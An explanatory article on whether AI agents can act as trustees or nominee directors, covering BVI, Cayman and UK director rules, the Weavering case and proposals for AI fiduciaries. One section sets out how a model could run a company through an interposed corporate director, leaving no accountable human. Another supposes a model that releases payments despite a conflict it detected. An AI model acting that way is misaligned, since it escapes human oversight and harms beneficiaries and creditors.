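# AI Agents as Trustees and Nominee Directors in Offshore Structures

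## Trusts, companies and what it takes to hold an office

A trustee is a person who owns property but must use it for someone else, or for a stated purpose. A director runs a company on its behalf. Both are offices, meaning that the holder has power over wealth that belongs to others, owes legal duties in using that power, and may have to defend its use in court. Both people and companies hold these offices, but whether an AI agent could is a more recent question. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making payments or agreeing contracts, without a person approving each step. The question matters most in offshore centres such as the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands, where local firms supply trustees and directors for a fee to clients who live elsewhere.

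### One family fortune, held three ways

Henrik Dahl, an invented example, is a retired ferry owner in Denmark with shares worth €40 million and a house in Lisbon. He wants these assets to support his daughter, who is thirty, and his son, who is fourteen, without putting either child in charge of them yet.

One way is a trust. Dahl transfers the shares and the house to Anna Reis, a lawyer, and signs a document that tells her to pay the children's living costs and to divide the capital when the son turns thirty. Dahl is the settlor, Reis the trustee and the children the beneficiaries. The share register and the land register now show Reis's name. She votes the shares, collects the dividends and can sell the house. She may not use any of this property for her own benefit, and if she does, the children can take her to court.

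The trust dates from around the twelfth century. According to the HCCH's *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026), knights fighting abroad and friars whose orders could not own property needed someone else to own things for them. (The HCCH is the Hague Conference on Private International Law, an intergovernmental body that drafts treaties on cross-border law.) The ordinary English courts let the legal owner do what he liked with the property, so cheated beneficiaries petitioned the king and later the Lord Chancellor. Those petitions led to equity, a second body of rules that gives beneficiaries their own interest in property the trustee legally owns. If Reis sells the house, the money from the sale belongs to the trust fund, just as the house did.

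The Hague Trusts Convention of 1985 lists a few characteristics of a trust, and the United Kingdom gave effect to it through the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*. The assets form a separate fund outside the trustee's own estate. Title to them is in the trustee's name, or in someone else's name on the trustee's behalf. The trustee has the power and the duty to manage the assets, and is accountable for doing so. The trustee also sues and defends lawsuits in that capacity, because a trust in the English tradition is a relationship between people and cannot appear in court. Where the law of the trust so provides, the trustee's personal creditors cannot claim the fund if the trustee goes bankrupt. These characteristics require a trustee who can own property and whom a court can hold to account.

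Dahl could instead form a company, Dahl Holdings, and transfer the shares and the house to it. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Dahl Holdings then owns the house, and Dahl owns shares in Dahl Holdings, which carry votes and a claim to dividends. He can leave those shares to his children. The directors make the decisions. In English law and the systems descended from it, they owe their duties to the company, so when a director diverts its money, the company normally sues, through a new board or a liquidator. A shareholder can bring that claim only in limited circumstances. If the company runs up debts, Dahl usually loses no more than he put in. Dahl Holdings is a shell company because it only holds assets and has no business of its own. The term covers ordinary family holding companies as well as fronts for crime.

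A foundation has its own assets and purposes but no owners, and a council or board runs it. Under Austria's Private Foundations Act of 1993, one of the HCCH's examples, the founder dedicates assets to a chosen purpose, and the foundation becomes a legal person when it is entered in the commercial register. Dahl's children could receive payments from such a foundation without owning any of it, and the statute and the founding document would determine what they could enforce in court. The HCCH places foundations of this kind outside the trusts convention because the foundation, not a trustee, owns the assets.

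Wealthy families often stack these structures. A trust company (a company whose business is acting as trustee) might hold every share in Dahl Holdings, which in turn owns the house. Each layer has an office that someone has to fill.

### Loyalty, care and judgement

Unlike a salesman, Reis has a fiduciary duty, the duty of someone entrusted with another's affairs to act loyally for that person and not for personal gain. The UK Supreme Court considered this distinction in August 2025, in a case about car loans. Buyers had argued that dealers who took commissions from lenders owed the buyers loyalty when arranging the finance. The judges disagreed because any onlooker could see that the dealer was pursuing a sale, according to the court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025). A fiduciary is a person who consciously takes on responsibility for another's property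 or affairs, and who knows or should know that the other will expect loyalty. Trustees and directors are settled examples of fiduciaries.

A fiduciary therefore may not profit from the position, or enter a situation where personal interest conflicts with the duty, unless the person owed the duty gives fully informed consent. Reis may not buy the Lisbon house from the trust for herself without that consent. She may, however, have to choose between the daughter's interests and the son's, and she meets her duty if she chooses disinterestedly. The court looks at the outward facts to decide whether someone has taken on such a duty. Software that manages a fund could do much of what a court would look for, but the formula still starts from a person who assumes responsibility, and the judges, who were deciding a case about car dealers, had no reason to consider anything other than a person.

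A trustee who puts the whole fund into one failing company without reading its accounts may be perfectly loyal and still breach the duty of care. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper by anonymous authors on AI and the American law of agency, describes the standard of care there as the diligence and competence one would expect in similar circumstances. An AI model has no bank account, so it looks harder to tempt into disloyalty than a human being. But *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that its loyalty is divided by construction, because the company that trained it, the company that hosts it, the developer who wrote its instructions and the user all steer what it does, and the developer's instructions can override the user's. A human employee of a trust company also takes orders from several directions, so divided instructions cannot by themselves disqualify anyone. The difference is that the trust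 company owes the beneficiaries a duty that outranks its own commercial interests, and a court can make it pay for putting those interests first.

Trustees must also make their own decisions. In *Justifying (or Not) the Office of Trusteeship*, the legal scholar James Penner (2021) prefers the word "judgement" to "discretion", because a trustee has no personal freedom in the matter and must decide based solely on the interests of those the office serves. At common law, trustees could delegate only tasks that need no judgement, such as collecting rent. Modern statutes often allow more, and the Hague convention leaves the extent of delegation to the law governing the trust.

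### An office is more than a job

Agents also owe loyalty, so a duty of loyalty is not enough to make a role an office. In law, an agent is someone whom a principal authorises to deal with others on the principal's behalf, like the broker who sells Dahl's shares. Penner argues that the difference lies in what happens when the relationship ends. Dahl can dismiss the broker immediately, even in breach of contract, and then sell the shares himself or hire another broker on different terms. He cannot do this to Reis unless the trust document clearly gives him the power to remove her. If she dies or proves unfit, someone must replace her, and in the UK the last resort is a state official called the Public Trustee. Her successor takes on the same duties and powers.

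Directors are a closer case, because shareholders can usually vote them out. But a company needs directors, whereas Dahl can do without a broker, and each new director owes the same duties as the last one.

An "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense. *Agents Aren't Agents* treats the party that deploys the system as the legal agent, if there is one at all. An AI that Dahl could switch off or re-instruct whenever he disliked its decisions would be even less like a trustee, whatever title he gave it, and would be in the same position as the broker but without the liability.

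### Why people go offshore, and why they use nominees

Many reasons for using an offshore centre are lawful and ordinary. A fund with investors from Japan, Brazil and Germany may choose the Cayman Islands because they levy no income tax on the fund, so investors pay tax at home without an extra layer of tax on the fund itself. Both Cayman and the British Virgin Islands apply law derived from England's, with a final appeal to the Privy Council in London. Some families want protection from an unstable government, or want fewer people to know what they own.

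Others want a particular rule. The Hague convention lets a settlor choose the law that governs a trust, even a law with no other connection to the family. In England, adult beneficiaries can generally end a trust early and take the money if they all agree. Penner notes that a Bahamian statute limits that right where a material purpose of the settlor remains. Dahl might pick Bahamian law for that reason, but a court elsewhere can still apply its own mandatory rules protecting spouses, heirs and creditors.

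The same privacy and distance also help people hide income from a tax office, assets from a divorcing spouse, or stolen money from the police. These people often rely on nominees. A nominee director is formally appointed to a company's board but in practice follows someone else's wishes, and a nominee shareholder holds shares for someone else. Nominees have honest uses, such as meeting a legal requirement for a local resident on the board or representing a lender there. Some people abuse them to conceal the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever the register shows. A later section explains how chains of companies conceal owners.

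A trustee can also act as a nominee by simply doing what the settlor asks. Settlors commonly give trustees a "letter of wishes", a non-binding note on how they would like the money spent, and update it whenever they like. Consulting Dahl about his children's needs is good practice, but letting him decide is not. Penner quotes the trust lawyer Christopher McCall's complaint that most trustees are "puppets who charge a high fee for being told what to do". If the trustee does only what it is told, the settlor's creditors or former spouse may persuade a court to treat the fund as still his. An AI trustee built to follow a settlor's messages exactly would raise that risk, while one that sometimes refused him would be closer to what the office requires.

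### Why software is not a legal person

Lawyers generally recognise two kinds of legal person: human beings, and entities to which the law gives rights and duties. The second group is flexible, and *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand. The paper describes personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that can differ from one kind of person to another. That account does not rule out software in principle, but no AI has received legal personality so far, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) reports that Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a person. Ohio's *House Bill 469*, which went to a House committee after its introduction, would also bar AI systems from serving as company officers or directors.

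An AI's actions therefore have legal consequences only through some person or entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. In July 2026 a panel of English lawyers reached a similar starting point in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to the law firm Freshfields, it concludes that AI systems cannot be liable and that existing English law can generally allocate responsibility among the people and companies around them. That conclusion covers non-deliberate harms. Much of the worst misconduct by trustees and directors is deliberate, and it is less certain that existing law can allocate responsibility for it. The Law Commission points out that a claim for "knowing receipt" of trust property depends on what the recipient knew,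 and that the knowledge has to be a person's. If software accepted the stolen money and no human looked, a claimant may struggle to show that anyone knew.

The Law Commission lists closing such gaps as an argument for making AI a legal person, along with the encouragement this might give developers. Its paper also warns that developers could use AI persons to shield themselves from liability. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI person without assets could not pay a judgment, and raises the question of whether a model is still the same person after retraining. That question has practical importance for a trustee, because title to the fund and liability for past breaches must both attach to a particular person. Still, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), there is little doubt that a state acting alone could give AI some form of personality, and other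 states would probably recognise it. A small jurisdiction that competes for company registrations might find that attractive.

### Tool, controller or office-holder

Discussions of "AI trustees" and "AI directors" often run together three arrangements that have very different legal results.

In the simplest arrangement, Reis remains trustee and uses AI as a tool to choose investments, prepare accounts or even send payments. She holds title and answers for the outcome. The difficulty is how much she may leave to the software, and whether she keeps checking it. If she approves every recommendation unread, she is in effect the software's nominee. The Law Commission describes "automation complacency", the tendency of people to monitor a system less closely as it improves.

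AI can also control an entity that holds the office. Suppose Dahl appoints a company, Reis Trustees Ltd, and software makes all its decisions. The register shows an ordinary company, which can own the house. The children can sue it, though that right may be worth little if the company has no money or insurance. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Organizations* that software can gain the practical abilities of a legal person under existing law by "inhabiting" a company in this way.

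The remaining possibility is that AI holds the office itself, with the trust document naming the model as trustee. This fails today because the model cannot take title to the shares and the children could not sue it. A director does not need to hold title to property but must be able to owe duties, and national rules differ on whether a director must be human.

### Appointment, performance, answerability

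Any proposal to put an AI in charge of a trust, foundation or company has to pass three tests, and passing one is little indication that it will pass the others.

The question of appointment is whether the law allows an AI to hold the office. The answer depends on the office, the jurisdiction and which of the three arrangements is meant. The question of performance is whether the AI can do the work, which means staying loyal when its operator or the settlor wants something else, taking proper care, and exercising judgement that a court could later review. A capable model might well do better than a human nominee who signs every document they are sent, and the law might still not allow its appointment. The question of answerability is who pays when the fund is gone. Dahl's son, at thirty, would need a defendant he can identify, in a court with power over that defendant, with enough money to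 make good the loss.

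## Who may be a company director in the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and Britain

On 13 May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, announced that a computer program had joined its board as an equal member, according to Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014). The program, VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences), analysed biotechnology companies as possible investments and helped approve two of them. Newspapers called it the world's first AI company director, although a collaborator of the firm admitted at the time that it was not yet really AI.

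VITAL was not a director under Hong Kong company law either, as Florian Möslein points out in *Robots in the Boardroom*. One of the firm's partners later explained that the board treated it as a member with observer status. An observer follows the discussion but has no binding vote.

A new Companies Ordinance had come into force in Hong Kong ten weeks before the announcement. It requires every private company to have at least one director who is a natural person (a human being), according to the Hong Kong Companies Registry's *Corporate Directorship*. Other companies may fill the remaining seats, unless the private company belongs to a listed group. VITAL was neither a human being nor a company, so it could not be a director. The human directors could follow its analysis as closely as they liked, but each investment was legally their decision.

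Hong Kong requires one human director and allows corporate directors, meaning companies that serve as directors of other companies. The British Virgin Islands (BVI) also allows corporate directors but does not require a human director.

### The British Virgin Islands

The BVI Business Companies Act 2004, reprinted with amendments to January 2026 in the law firm Conyers' *BVI Business Companies Act and Related Legislation* (2026), requires a company to have at least one director at all times. It bars anyone under 18, undischarged bankrupts, people whom the insolvency legislation disqualifies or restricts, and anyone whom the company's own constitution rules out. None of these exclusions requires a director to be human, and other sections provide for corporate directors. For example, the register of directors must show a corporate director's name, registration number and registered office,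 and a vacancy arises when a director "that is not an individual, ceases to exist". One company can therefore be the only director of another.

An AI model cannot be a director because the Act allows only a "person" to take the office, and that person must first consent in writing. *Understanding Director Appointments Under BVI Company Law*, a guide from the corporate services firm Ascentium, states that a director must be a legal person. A model could produce a letter of consent, but the letter would bind nobody because the model has no legal existence.

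The appointment and filing rules are also a practical hurdle. A new company's registered agent, the local firm that receives official and court papers for it, must appoint the first director within 15 days of incorporation. The company must then file the director's details with the Registrar. For an individual, these include date and place of birth, nationality and home address.

Many BVI companies have nominee directors, but Carey Olsen's *Duties of a Director under British Virgin Islands Law* (2015), another law firm guide, states that BVI law does not recognise the concept. Anyone who accepts the appointment takes on all the duties and liabilities of a director, whatever they have privately agreed with the owner. For subsidiaries and joint ventures, however, the Act lets the company's constitution expressly permit a director to put the parent company's or a shareholder's interests first.

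According to Maples' *Directors Duties in the BVI* (2026), the duties of appointed directors also bind de facto directors, who act as directors without a formal appointment, and shadow directors, whose instructions the appointed directors are accustomed to following. If Dahl Holdings were a BVI company and Henrik Dahl ran it through a nominee who routinely followed his instructions, Dahl would probably be a shadow director.

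### The Cayman Islands

The Cayman Islands regulates directors more closely, but only for some companies. Its *Directors Registration and Licensing Law, 2014* covers directors of regulated mutual funds and certain securities businesses, called "covered entities". A human director of a covered entity must register with the Cayman Islands Monetary Authority, the financial regulator. Someone who sits on the boards of twenty or more such entities needs a licence as a professional director. Acting without registration is an offence that carries a fine of 50,000 dollars, twelve months in prison, or both.

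A company can be a director of a fund if it obtains a licence. It must have at least two natural persons on its own board, both registered or licensed, and it needs the regulator's written approval before adding anyone else. The regulator can reject anyone who is not "fit and proper", a test that covers honesty, integrity and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. The company must also carry at least one million dollars of insurance per claim. Mourant's *The Director Registration and Licensing Regime in the Cayman Islands*, a more recent guide, describes the same requirement for two approved humans and gives an annual licence fee of US$9,760. Firms already licensed to manage companies or administer funds do not need this licence.

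A capable AI model might meet the competence part of that test. It would fail on financial soundness because it owns nothing, and it is unclear what its reputation would consist of. Möslein makes a similar point about European banking rules, which require board members to be of "sufficiently good repute".

However, according to Mondaq's *CIMA Requires the Registration or Licensing of Certain Types of Directors*, most exempted companies, the usual Cayman form for business conducted abroad, are not covered entities, so they do not face the test. Cayman law otherwise permits corporate directors. If Dahl Holdings were a Cayman company, a corporate director could run it without the two approved humans that a fund's corporate director must have.

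### Britain

The *Companies Act 2006* requires a private company to have at least one director and a public company at least two. At least one director must be a natural person, but the others may be companies. If a company has no human director, the government can direct it to appoint one within one to three months. If the company does not comply, it commits an offence, as does every responsible officer, including a shadow director.

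Parliament voted in 2015 for a stricter rule. A new section, 156A, would allow only natural persons to be directors and make any other appointment void. Existing corporate directors would cease to be directors about a year after the section took effect. The government could allow exceptions by regulation, for example where a regulator approves the appointment, but the company would still need at least one human director.

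More than ten years later, the general ban is still not in force. The section came into force in March 2024 for "specified purposes" only, and the statute as of August 2026 shows no wider commencement. Gateley's *Directors Disqualification and Corporate Directors* reports that the government has confirmed it intends to bring in the restriction but has not set a date. For now, a company can be a director in Britain if at least one other director is a human being.

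### Stricter rules in India and Delaware

India's Companies Act 2013 rules out corporate directors by requiring every board to consist of individuals. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, has the same rule for corporations. Its statute, as Möslein quotes it, requires one or more directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person".

Delaware is less strict about officers, the executives who run a corporation day to day under the board. Its provision on officers, like California's, refers only to "persons". Möslein concludes that a legal entity could be an officer in such a state, acting through one of its own authorised officers. A few places are even less strict. Liechtenstein, for example, allows legal entities to sit on the board.

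### The indirect route through a corporate director

Suppose Dahl wants software to run Dahl Holdings as a BVI company. He cannot appoint the model, but he could proceed as follows.

1. He forms a second BVI company, Helm Ltd. The registered agent appoints a director to it, because every company must have one.
2. He writes into Helm's constitution that its director must carry out the model's decisions. The Act gives directors the power to manage a company, but it lets the constitution modify or limit that power.
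3. Helm consents in writing to become a director, and Dahl, as shareholder of Dahl Holdings, appoints it.
4. The register of Dahl Holdings now shows Helm as its sole director. When the model decides to sell some shares, Helm passes the resolution and Dahl Holdings sells them.

Helm, not the model, owes the director's duties. It is less certain that a court would accept the clause in step 2, because a director who must obey a model regardless of the result can hardly claim to act in good faith.

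The plan's weak point is that Helm also needs a director. If that director is a human being, a person with legal duties is still behind the software, even if they only sign. If it is a third company, that company needs a director too. The BVI rules on appointment do not require the chain to end with a human being, so in theory two companies could direct each other. In practice, a registered agent would have to appoint the first director of each, and registered agents are regulated local firms with little reason to take that risk for a client who will not name a responsible person.

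If a company has no director, the Act also treats any person who manages it, or who supervises its management, as a director. Together with the rules on de facto and shadow directors, this would let a court pursue Dahl if he kept instructing the model, or perhaps an engineer who rewrote its instructions whenever its decisions seemed wrong. Because each of these rules depends on finding a person who did something, a court would have more difficulty if Dahl had died and nobody had instructed the model for years.

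Elsewhere the route closes at different points, or not at all.

| Company that Dahl wants the software to run | Can Helm be a director? | Where a human being is required |
|---|---|---|
| BVI company | Yes, even the only one | Nowhere in the appointment rules |
| Cayman regulated fund | Yes, with a licence | Two approved humans on Helm's own board |
| Most other Cayman companies | Yes | Not under the 2014 law |
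| British company | Yes, until the general ban takes effect | One on the company's board |
| Hong Kong private company outside a listed group | Yes | One on the company's board |
| Indian company or Delaware corporation | No | Every seat on the board |

The British and Hong Kong rules require a human director but don't ensure human control. Möslein notes that the British rule prevents an autonomous system from taking exclusive control of a company. But a British company could have one human director and two corporate directors that follow the same model. If the board decides by majority, the corporate directors would outvote the human whenever they disagreed. Cayman's rule for funds is stronger because it requires two approved people within the corporate director, though the appointment rules don't stop them from approving everything without reading it.

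Even an all-human board can copy a model's answers into its resolutions. Möslein argues that directors may delegate decisions to software but must keep the ultimate management of the company. In his view, they must choose the system carefully, understand in outline how it works, and supervise it. In India and Delaware, that duty of supervision is therefore the main protection. Its value depends on whether courts enforce it against directors who only sign documents, the issue in the Weavering litigation in Cayman.

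### American states that rule out AI directors

The American states of Idaho and Utah passed laws against AI personhood in 2022 and 2024, and both are in force. Neither law mentions company offices, but an AI that is not a legal person cannot hold an office open only to persons.

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* is more specific. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as learning or problem solving. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which advises the state's legislators, the bill would declare such systems nonsentient for all legal purposes. It would also bar them from being officers, directors, managers or spouses. The bill's sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that courts must find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

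The bill had not left its House committee by April 2026, according to the Ohio House, and it will lapse unless it passes before the legislature's two-year term ends at the end of 2026. A similar bill in the Missouri House, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", would also bar AI from holding company offices.

These measures would make little difference to Dahl. American courts generally follow the internal affairs rule, under which the law of the place where a company was formed governs its inner workings, including who may sit on its board. An Ohio ban would therefore apply to Ohio companies but not to BVI companies. It might not stop Helm either, because Helm is a company and its own director could be human. Claggett's concern about people hiding behind machines is reasonable, but a ban on naming an AI as director would not stop a human or corporate director from handing every decision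 to one.

### Li's case for "artificial fiduciaries"

Zhaoyi Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, wants the law to move in the opposite direction and admit AI to corporate boards. Independent directors are supposed to watch managers for shareholders, but Li argues that few are truly independent and that term limits, outside audits and fuller disclosure have not solved the problem. The legal scholars Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson had already suggested that companies hire specialist firms to do the board's work. Li objects that such firms are still subject to human bias, and proposes an AI as an outside director instead.

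*Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) reviews in detail Li's scheme, under which AI directors would be a minority on the board and contribute through defined procedures, ideally with a role "between a human fiduciary and a tool". Legislatures would have to drop the rule that directors must be natural persons. Li also suggests that they require a minimum number of human directors, set terms and voting rights for AI directors, and give shareholders a right to sue them.

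Li takes a central premise from the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argued, in discussing AI judges, that society needs compassionate judgment but not necessarily compassionate judges. By the same reasoning, what matters is whether an AI can achieve the results that fiduciary law is meant to secure, regardless of what goes on inside it.

This works better for some duties than for others. The BVI standard of care, for example, is what a reasonable director would do in the same circumstances, and a court can compare an AI's decision with that. But a BVI director must also act honestly and in what the director *believes* to be the company's best interests. Möslein observes that the duty of good faith rests on human beliefs and incentives and does not fit the way software reaches decisions. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Marks builds on in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would judge AI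 systems by objective standards instead of by mental state. A court would then ask whether the decision favoured an outsider without asking what the AI intended. That could catch a sale at half price to the manager's brother, but would be less useful against a long series of small choices that each look defensible and all help the same person.

Li acknowledges that an AI director may be biased or too opaque to check, that its advice may look more objective than it is, and that human directors may defer to it until it becomes a "super director" who dominates the board. Li proposes transparency, ethical frameworks and clear guidelines for its use. These remedies are sensible but general, and they leave a problem with independence, the main benefit Li claims. Li suggests that companies could train their AI directors on scenarios from past decisions, but if the scenarios come from the same company,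 the AI may learn the habits of the board it is supposed to challenge. Li accepts that the coders and the people who hire them must be impartial, so shareholders still have to trust somebody whom the managers may have chosen.

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Robert Rhee sets a stricter condition. He calls an AI manager a "nonstarter" if it cannot fulfil a manager's core legal duty, and he argues that nothing should run a firm unless the law can subject it to duty and accountability. Li's proposed right to sue the AI is an attempt to meet that kind of demand, but an AI without assets could not pay.

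Heminway also remains unconvinced and would not raise the idea with the boards she serves on or advises. She thinks too many questions are still open, although she finds Li's concerns useful for Delaware's plan for a new type of company that AI would direct. She also asks how Li's artificial fiduciaries differ from the public AI tools that directors already rely on. The practical difference may be small, since a board can follow a tool's advice as readily as a colleague's, but the legal difference is large. Directors answer for how they use a tool, whereas an AI with a vote would share the decision but could not share the liability.

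Li's safeguards also assume a large company with a human majority on its board and shareholders who can sue. Many offshore companies have a single director and a single owner, so an AI serving as the director would have no human colleagues to question it. Cayman's insurance rule for the corporate directors of funds would be easier to apply to AI directors. If a legislature admitted them, it could require the firm that supplies them to hold similar cover, so that a company that lost money would at least have an insurer to claim against.

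## The Weavering case and what a nominee director must do

Stefan Peterson and Hans Ekstrom were the only directors of a Cayman hedge fund, the Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund, from its incorporation in April 2003 until it collapsed in March 2009. In 2011 a judge ordered each of them to pay the fund's liquidators US$111 million for failing to do the job. In 2015 an appeal court cancelled the order, although it agreed that both men had breached their duties. *Weavering Litigation* (2015), by Ogier, the law firm that acted for the liquidators, calls the appeal decision the leading Cayman authority on how fund directors must supervise and on when a clause in the company's rules excuses them.

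### Two relatives on the board

A London firm controlled by Magnus Peterson managed the Weavering fund. The fund's directors were his younger brother Stefan, who worked full time for an insurance company in Oslo, and their stepfather, Hans Ekstrom, who was about 79 when he took the post and had long been retired from running a Swedish bank's trustee department. Neither took a fee. The Irish Stock Exchange, which listed the fund's shares, required two independent directors, and both men qualified on paper. In *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Stefan Peterson and Hans Ekstrom* (2011), Justice Andrew Jones of the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands found it hard to avoid the conclusion that Magnus Peterson chose relatives to satisfy the rules without having "a real board of directors".

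The fund had promised investors that it would expose no more than 20 per cent of its gross assets to any one counterparty (the other side of a contract), and that it would make private contracts such as interest rate swaps only with major banks. From 2005 Magnus Peterson broke both promises by recording thirty swaps with Weavering Capital Fund, a BVI company he had used for earlier business, which had almost no money to pay what it owed. The fund would profit from the swaps when interest rates fell. Ekstrom and Stefan Peterson had been Weavering Capital Fund's only directors and believed it had been dormant since 2003.

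The swaps were fictitious and hid heavy trading losses. Their reported value rose from US$15.9 million at the end of 2005 to US$626.6 million at the end of 2008. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, investors asked for their money back. Between 24 November and 26 February the fund paid out US$141.6 million at prices that included the swaps' reported value. Jones put the overpayment at at least US$111 million. The fund went into liquidation on 19 March 2009.

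### What the directors signed

Magnus Peterson wrote the minutes of the board's quarterly meetings from a template. All but one set recorded that the manager had kept within the investment limits. In June 2005 the manager's office emailed the directors the fund's audited accounts and a letter to the auditors. Less than six hours later Stefan Peterson replied that the directors had faxed back the signed documents, adding "Hope it was the right version." In 2007 both directors signed agreements that supposedly appointed a new company, of which they were also directors, as the fund's manager. Jones called the agreements a sham. In December 2008 Ekstrom signed minutes of two meetings that had never taken place.

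The liquidators based their claim on a report the directors barely read. PNC, the Dublin firm that kept the fund's accounts, sent the directors a report of five to seven pages every quarter. The seven-page report they received on 6 November 2008 had a new four-line section on its last page, headed "Prices", and the final line named Weavering Capital Fund as the counterparty to the swaps. Ekstrom read the first four pages and glanced at the rest. Stefan Peterson said he had looked at the last page but missed the note. If either had taken in the note, he would have seen that about three-quarters of the fund's reported value depended on a company he thought was dormant. At that point the fund had not yet made the US$141.6 million of payments.

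### The duties the courts named

Jones held that directors must inform themselves about the company, which meant understanding the fund's financial position. He thought the two directors should have reviewed recent management accounts at each quarterly meeting, but they never asked for any.

Directors must also supervise the outside firms that handle a fund's investment and accounting. They may delegate this work, but they have to check that the firms do it and that no necessary task is left uncovered. PNC's contract did not require it to monitor the investment limits, and the fund disclosed this to investors in its offering document. The directors signed minutes declaring that the manager had respected the limits, but they had not found out whether anyone had checked.

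Finally, directors must use independent judgement. Jones wrote that they may not adopt "the posture of automatons" by signing whatever the manager gives them. He rejected the argument that unpaid directors owe lesser duties.

Sir John Chadwick gave the main judgment in the Cayman Islands Court of Appeal's *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Stefan Peterson and Hans Ekstrom* (2015). He agreed that the directors were in breach, but on a narrower ground. In 2003 they had resolved to look closely at the investment limits at each meeting, and PNC's reports were their only independent way to do this, so reasonable care required them to read the last page. He did not adopt Jones's longer list of what good directors do, such as circulating agendas and inviting the administrator to meetings. The directors had complained that this list reflected Jones's personal expectations, and Chadwick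 said the complaint was not fanciful. Cayman directors therefore know that they must supervise, but they have much less guidance on how to do it.

### Why they paid nothing

Under clause 182 of the fund's articles of association, its internal rules, the fund had to reimburse directors for liabilities they incurred in the job, and directors were not liable to the fund, unless the loss arose from their own "wilful neglect or default". Both courts took the meaning of that phrase from the 1925 English case *City Equitable*. A director's neglect is wilful if he knows he is breaching his duty and intends to, or if he is reckless, meaning he does not care whether he is in breach.

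Jones applied the first half of the test. Both men said they knew they had a duty to supervise, but they did nothing about it for almost six years, so he inferred that they had chosen not to supervise. In his view the clause protected directors who "do their incompetent best", and these two had not tried.

Chadwick held that the evidence did not support that inference. The liquidators' barrister had never challenged the directors' statements that they missed the note. Ekstrom had written "23/12", the date he signed, on the minutes of the two meetings that never happened, and Chadwick thought this suggested incompetence rather than a cover-up. The rest of the directors' conduct was as consistent with gross negligence as with a deliberate choice, and gross negligence was not enough.

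The liquidators also relied on recklessness, arguing that it would be odd to punish a director who wondered whether he was in breach and carried on, but excuse one who never thought about his duties. Chadwick traced the test to earlier railway cases, including one from 1877 about badly packed cheese. He concluded that a reckless director must at least suspect a breach and consciously decide to go ahead, because otherwise "wilful" would lose its full meaning. That is a fair reading of the clause, but it gives the most protection to directors who think least about their duties.

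The result depended on where the fund was formed. Legislation in England, Jersey and Guernsey makes terms relieving directors of liability unenforceable, according to Collas Crill's *Cayman Islands Court of Appeal untangles directors in the case of Weavering*, while Cayman still permits them.

### Software in the directors' seats

Suppose Magnus Peterson had instead appointed a corporate director whose decisions came from an AI model, as Dahl hoped to do with Helm Ltd.

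The model would probably have done better than either man at keeping informed. It would have read all seven pages, and it could have compared each quarterly report with the one before and noticed valuable swaps disappearing from the list. Cayman law also requires directors to use whatever skill they have, so a court could expect more of a model that can value swaps than of Ekstrom, who said he had no experience of such papers. But no report before November 2008 named the counterparty, although PNC knew who it was. PNC had once asked the directors what information they would like, and there is no evidence that they answered. To keep informed, a director must also ask for missing information, which a model cannot do if it sees only the files its controller uploads.

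A model could also check the 20 per cent limit every day, and PNC's contract would have shown that nobody else had agreed to do so. But supervisors have to be able to act on what they find. Jones said that in November 2008 competent directors would have called an emergency meeting, questioned Magnus Peterson, instructed lawyers and stopped the payments. A model would have needed control of the bank account and the power to hire a lawyer, and Magnus Peterson would have decided whether it got them.

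The duty to exercise independent judgement is the hardest to reconcile with a nominee director's job, because a controller hires a nominee to follow instructions. A model built to carry out Magnus Peterson's wishes would literally be an automaton. He could have had it set up to refuse improper requests, but he had strong reasons not to, and he could have replaced it the first time it refused. A human nominee is also replaceable, but one who might have to pay US$111 million has a reason to resign or ask questions. Software would not face that liability, so its designers would have to give it some other reason to resist.

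### What "wilful" could mean for a machine

Clause 182 covered "every Director, agent or officer". Software is none of these in law, so the clause would protect Helm, the company on the register, and a liquidator would have to prove that Helm's neglect was wilful. Courts usually look for a company's state of mind in the people who run it. If Helm's one human director never looked at the model's work and suspected nothing, a liquidator would struggle to prove a wilful breach, however bad the model's decisions were. The lawyers for Peterson and Ekstrom accepted that a director who suspects wrongdoing and deliberately turns a blind eye can be guilty of wilful neglect. Someone who installed the model to avoid having to look might be guilty on that basis, but the liquidator would still need evidence that they suspected wrongdoing.

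A court might instead treat the model's records as evidence of a state of mind. Stefan Peterson won partly because nobody disproved his claim to have missed four lines of text. A model's log would show that it had processed them, and might show that it had identified the conflict and released the payments anyway. If a human director had done that, it would look very much like the conscious decision Chadwick required. But the court would first have to accept that software can suspect something, and the Law Commission's view that only a person can have knowledge weighs against this.

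Drafters could avoid the problem by withdrawing protection for gross negligence as well. Chadwick quoted *Spread Trustee v Hutcheson*, a 2011 Privy Council decision about a trustee's clause, where the judges explained that gross negligence differs from ordinary negligence only in degree and can occur in good faith. A court can therefore judge it by comparing conduct with a standard, without deciding whether a machine has a mind. Such a clause would also have left Peterson and Ekstrom in a much weaker position. Large investors can demand that wording before they put money into a fund. In a shell company with one owner, the owner approves the articles, and the creditors who might later suffer have no say.

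### Human directors who rely on AI

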